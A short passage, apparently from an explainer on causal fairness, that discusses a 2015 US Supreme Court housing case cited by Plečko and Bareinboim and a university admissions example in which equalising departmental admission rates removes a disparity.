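The legal question is sometimes also about the decision rather than the protected attribute. Plečko and Bareinboim cite a 2015 US Supreme Court case on housing, under which a plaintiff must show a strong causal connection between a practice and a disparity. At the university, the practice is admitting 30% of applicants to one department and 60% to the other. Admitting 42% to each would fill the same number of places and eliminate the gap, whichever story is true. The auditor can work this out from the model and the applications, as long as the new rates don't change which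 departments people apply to.
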